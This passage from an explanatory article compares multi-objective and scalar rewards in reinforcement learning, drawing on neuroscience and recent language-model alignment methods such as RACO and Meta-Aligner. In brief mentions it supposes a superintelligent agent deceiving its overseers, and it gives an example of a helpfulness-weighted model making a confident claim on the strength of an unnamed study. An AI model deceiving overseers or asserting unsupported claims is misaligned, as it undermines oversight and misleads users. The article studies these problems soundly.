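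A designer could also subtract penalties for harm from a single reward, so the protection comes mainly from including these concerns at all. Giving each concern its own reward makes it easier to adjust and inspect. In their own work on side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that, for some problems, tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely took much longer than tuning a multi-objective one. Neither approach protects anything the designer left out. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers with either kind of reward.

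### Evidence from brains

Both groups use animals as evidence. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but Vamplew and colleagues argue that the animals it has produced pursue many aims, such as food, water, social contact and relief from pain. Animals receive several signals about salt alone, from taste receptors, the sensations of eating and detectors in the blood. Vamplew and colleagues add that pain requires an immediate response while the response to hunger can wait for hours or days, and conclude that one signal could not represent both.

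There is also evidence that brains convert the values of different rewards to a common scale. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The activity of some neurons tracked the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it was. Brain scans of people have shown activity in a nearby region that tracks the value of both food and money.

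Vamplew and colleagues accept that such a currency may exist but point out that its exchange rates change. For example, food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry. However, a single formula can produce changing exchange rates. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin defined reward as a reduction in the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state. Suppose an animal lacks 3 units of food and 4 of water, so the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Eating one unit reduces the distance by 0.53, and drinking one reduces it by 0.76. If the animal instead lacks 4 units of food and 3 of water, eating is worth more than drinking.

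Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept this reply even though they criticise scalar reward. They object that body temperature, blood acidity and similar variables are lethal beyond certain limits, so an animal has to keep them within a range and gains little from maximising them. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk below a fixed limit has a constrained goal, and such a goal can violate the independence and continuity conditions.

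Studies of dopamine, a chemical that many brain cells use to signal, are harder to interpret. Dopamine neurons typically respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Researchers long treated this prediction error as a single number sent throughout the brain. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues found that individual dopamine neurons in mice differed in how optimistic their predictions were, which would be expected if the brain learned a distribution of returns. In 2024 Rachel Lee and colleagues proposed that each neuron signals an error about a different feature of the animal's situation.

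Neither finding requires several objectives. A distribution can describe one kind of return, and the features in Lee and colleagues' model all help predict the same reward. Hamidi and Deacon attribute a more relevant finding to Weber and colleagues (2025), that several independent pathways carry reward signals from the body to the dopamine system. The brain could still combine these signals later.

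### Agents made of several sub-agents

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) used simulations to test whether separate learners help an agent keep several internal quantities, like an animal's food and water, near their ideal levels. One agent used a single network trained on a combined reward. The other had a separate learner for each need and chose the action with the highest total value across its learners.

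The agent with separate learners learned from less experience, coped better with unexpected disturbances and needed little of the random behaviour that designers usually add to make agents explore. It already tried different things because different learners dominated the choice as the most urgent need changed. In a larger set of simulations, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) found that such agents also adapted better to changes in the environment and coped better as the number of needs grew.

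Both agents were trying to satisfy the same needs, so the experiments show that separate learners helped the agent learn, not that a single number couldn't express its goal. The agent with separate learners also added their values into a single number before each action.

Adding values this way can cause deadlock. Suppose a robot stands between two wards with one item that either could use. Each ward's learner assigns 1 to delivering the item to its own ward and 0 to delivering it to the other, so going to either ward has a total value of 1. Each learner calculates the value of waiting as if its own ward will get the item on the next step, which gives 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9. The total for waiting is therefore 1.8, so the robot never moves. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed in 2003 that the learners can avoid this kind of error by learning from the action the whole agent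 takes next, instead of the action each learner values most.

### Language models with conflicting aims

In most experiments on language models, the user chooses a weight for each aim, and the researchers test how well the model still meets one aim when the other gets more weight. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, wanted good, short summaries of Reddit posts. They used 92,858 pairs of summaries in which people had picked the better one, and counted the shorter one as better on conciseness. In 60% of the pairs, people had picked the longer summary.

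Each aim has its own DPO-style training loss, which gives a direction for changing the model. The usual method multiplies each direction by its aim's weight and adds the results. Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, and quality improves fastest in the direction (1, 0) and conciseness in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is (0.68, 0.16). A small step in that direction improves quality but makes the summaries longer, whereas a small step in the direction (0.5, 0.8) would improve both.

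Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, adjusts the weighted direction to help whichever aim would otherwise improve least. It also stops this adjustment from giving an aim more weight than the user did. They tested it on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, using five weights on quality from 0.2 to 0.8. RACO gave the best trade-offs for both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods compared improved the Llama model's quality measure, but only RACO also improved its conciseness.

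That test used 2,000 pairs of existing summaries and measured how strongly each model favoured the better or shorter one. In another test, the models summarised 2,000 posts, and judge models scored the summaries for quality and faithfulness to the original. RACO again gave the best trade-offs.

The results were less consistent when Chen and colleagues trained four models to be helpful and harmless. GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers against those of two other methods, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53.0% to 76.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method. It won 47.0% to 71.1% with equal weights, and as few as 43.4% in one case with a weight of 0.2. Chen and colleagues explain that with that last weight, the other methods gained harmlessness by giving up much more helpfulness, which this judge penalised less.

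RACO still depends on a weighted sum. Its convergence theorem shows that training approaches a point where no small change improves the weighted total of the losses. There may be many such points, and RACO changes the path training takes to reach one.

In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a second network to set the weights for each prompt during training. The language model takes the weights as an input, so a user can later change its behaviour without retraining it. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and a 4-billion-parameter model for general conversation, then measured average scores on 2,000 test prompts.

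For conversation, their method gave better trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness than the alternatives, including a 2025 method by Lin and colleagues in which a single reward model takes the user's weights and guides another language model as it writes. For summaries, their method roughly matched Reward Soups on two measures of quality. Reward Soups needs more training runs because it trains a separate model for each aim and averages the models' parameters.

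The second network is trained partly on the scores that the language model's own answers receive. If an answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, the formula gives helpfulness a target weight of 88%. That weight reflects what the answer achieved, which may differ from what the prompt called for. Xu and colleagues got worse results with weights from this formula alone than with random weights. Their full method also learns from how well the language model can use the weights.

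### Problems that remain

A robot that stores two values for each route still has to choose one route. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their agents also reduce vectors to single numbers, but the agents do this internally, after learning from the vector. Waiting helps if the rule for combining the values may change, or if the separate values make learning easier. If the hospital would have used the same weights from the start and never changed them, the robot may choose the same route either way.

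The person making the final choice also needs a manageable list. If 100 options have independent random scores on two measures, about 5 are on the Pareto front on average. With three measures the average is about 14, and it keeps growing as designers add more measures.

Each value can also be a bad proxy for what it is meant to measure. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks whether touring musicians are usually unfaithful. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model mostly agrees and cites an unnamed study. If the helpfulness score rewards confident claims like this one, keeping it separate from the harmlessness score does not fix that flaw.

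A version of the optimiser's curse affects limits. Suppose many routes have a true collision risk of 4% and the robot's estimates have a standard error of one percentage point. About 16% of these routes will appear to meet a 3% limit. A robot that searches for fast routes within the limit will find some of these routes, so the hospital should set the limit lower than the risk it can accept or test the chosen routes again.

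Vectors can't express every goal either. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, studied when a designer can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones by giving the agent several Markov rewards and setting a minimum for each return. In the earlier corridor example, the hospital wanted the robot to keep to the same side in both corridors. No single Markov reward could express this, but two can. The first gives 1 for keeping left in the first corridor and −1 for keeping left in the second, and the second is the negative of the first. If both totals must be at least 0, left-left and right-right pass, and the two mixed policies fail.

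Suppose the robot tosses a coin in each corridor to choose a side. It changes sides on half its trips, but both of its average totals are 0, so it passes. Adding more rewards cannot fix this. Miura proved that suitable rewards and minimums exist only if no unacceptable policy is an average of acceptable ones, measured by how often each policy takes each action in each situation. The coin-tossing robot is such an average, because it keeps left half the time in each corridor, as does an equal mixture of left-left and right-right.

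Suitable rewards always exist if all the policies are deterministic and no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. The designer needs at most one reward for each unacceptable policy, but there may be very many such policies. The result also shows only how to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, so the designer needs something more to rank them. For the corridor task, the memory described earlier is a simpler solution.

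A cautious rule can leave an agent with no plan it is allowed to carry out. Suppose the storeroom robot may act only if a plan is better than doing nothing under every reading of the request. The cautious plan passes under the two original readings. If the designer adds an unlikely third reading, in which the manager wants to keep the boxes, neither plan passes and the robot waits. It needs a fallback, such as asking the manager or ignoring very improbable readings.

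The choice of method depends mostly on what the designer knows and what is likely to change.

| Situation | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The trade-offs are known, stable and concern averages | A single weighted score | Later changes may require retraining |
| Priorities may change, but the list of concerns is stable | Vector rewards and a set of policies | More computation and too many options |
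| People can state an acceptable level of risk or harm | A constraint | An average can hide rare disasters |
| One concern outranks another | A strict priority with a tolerance | The lower concern may hardly count |
| The goal is unclear in new situations | Several readings of the objective | The right reading may be missing |
| A mistake would be costly and there is time to check | Asking a person | Delay and mistaken answers |
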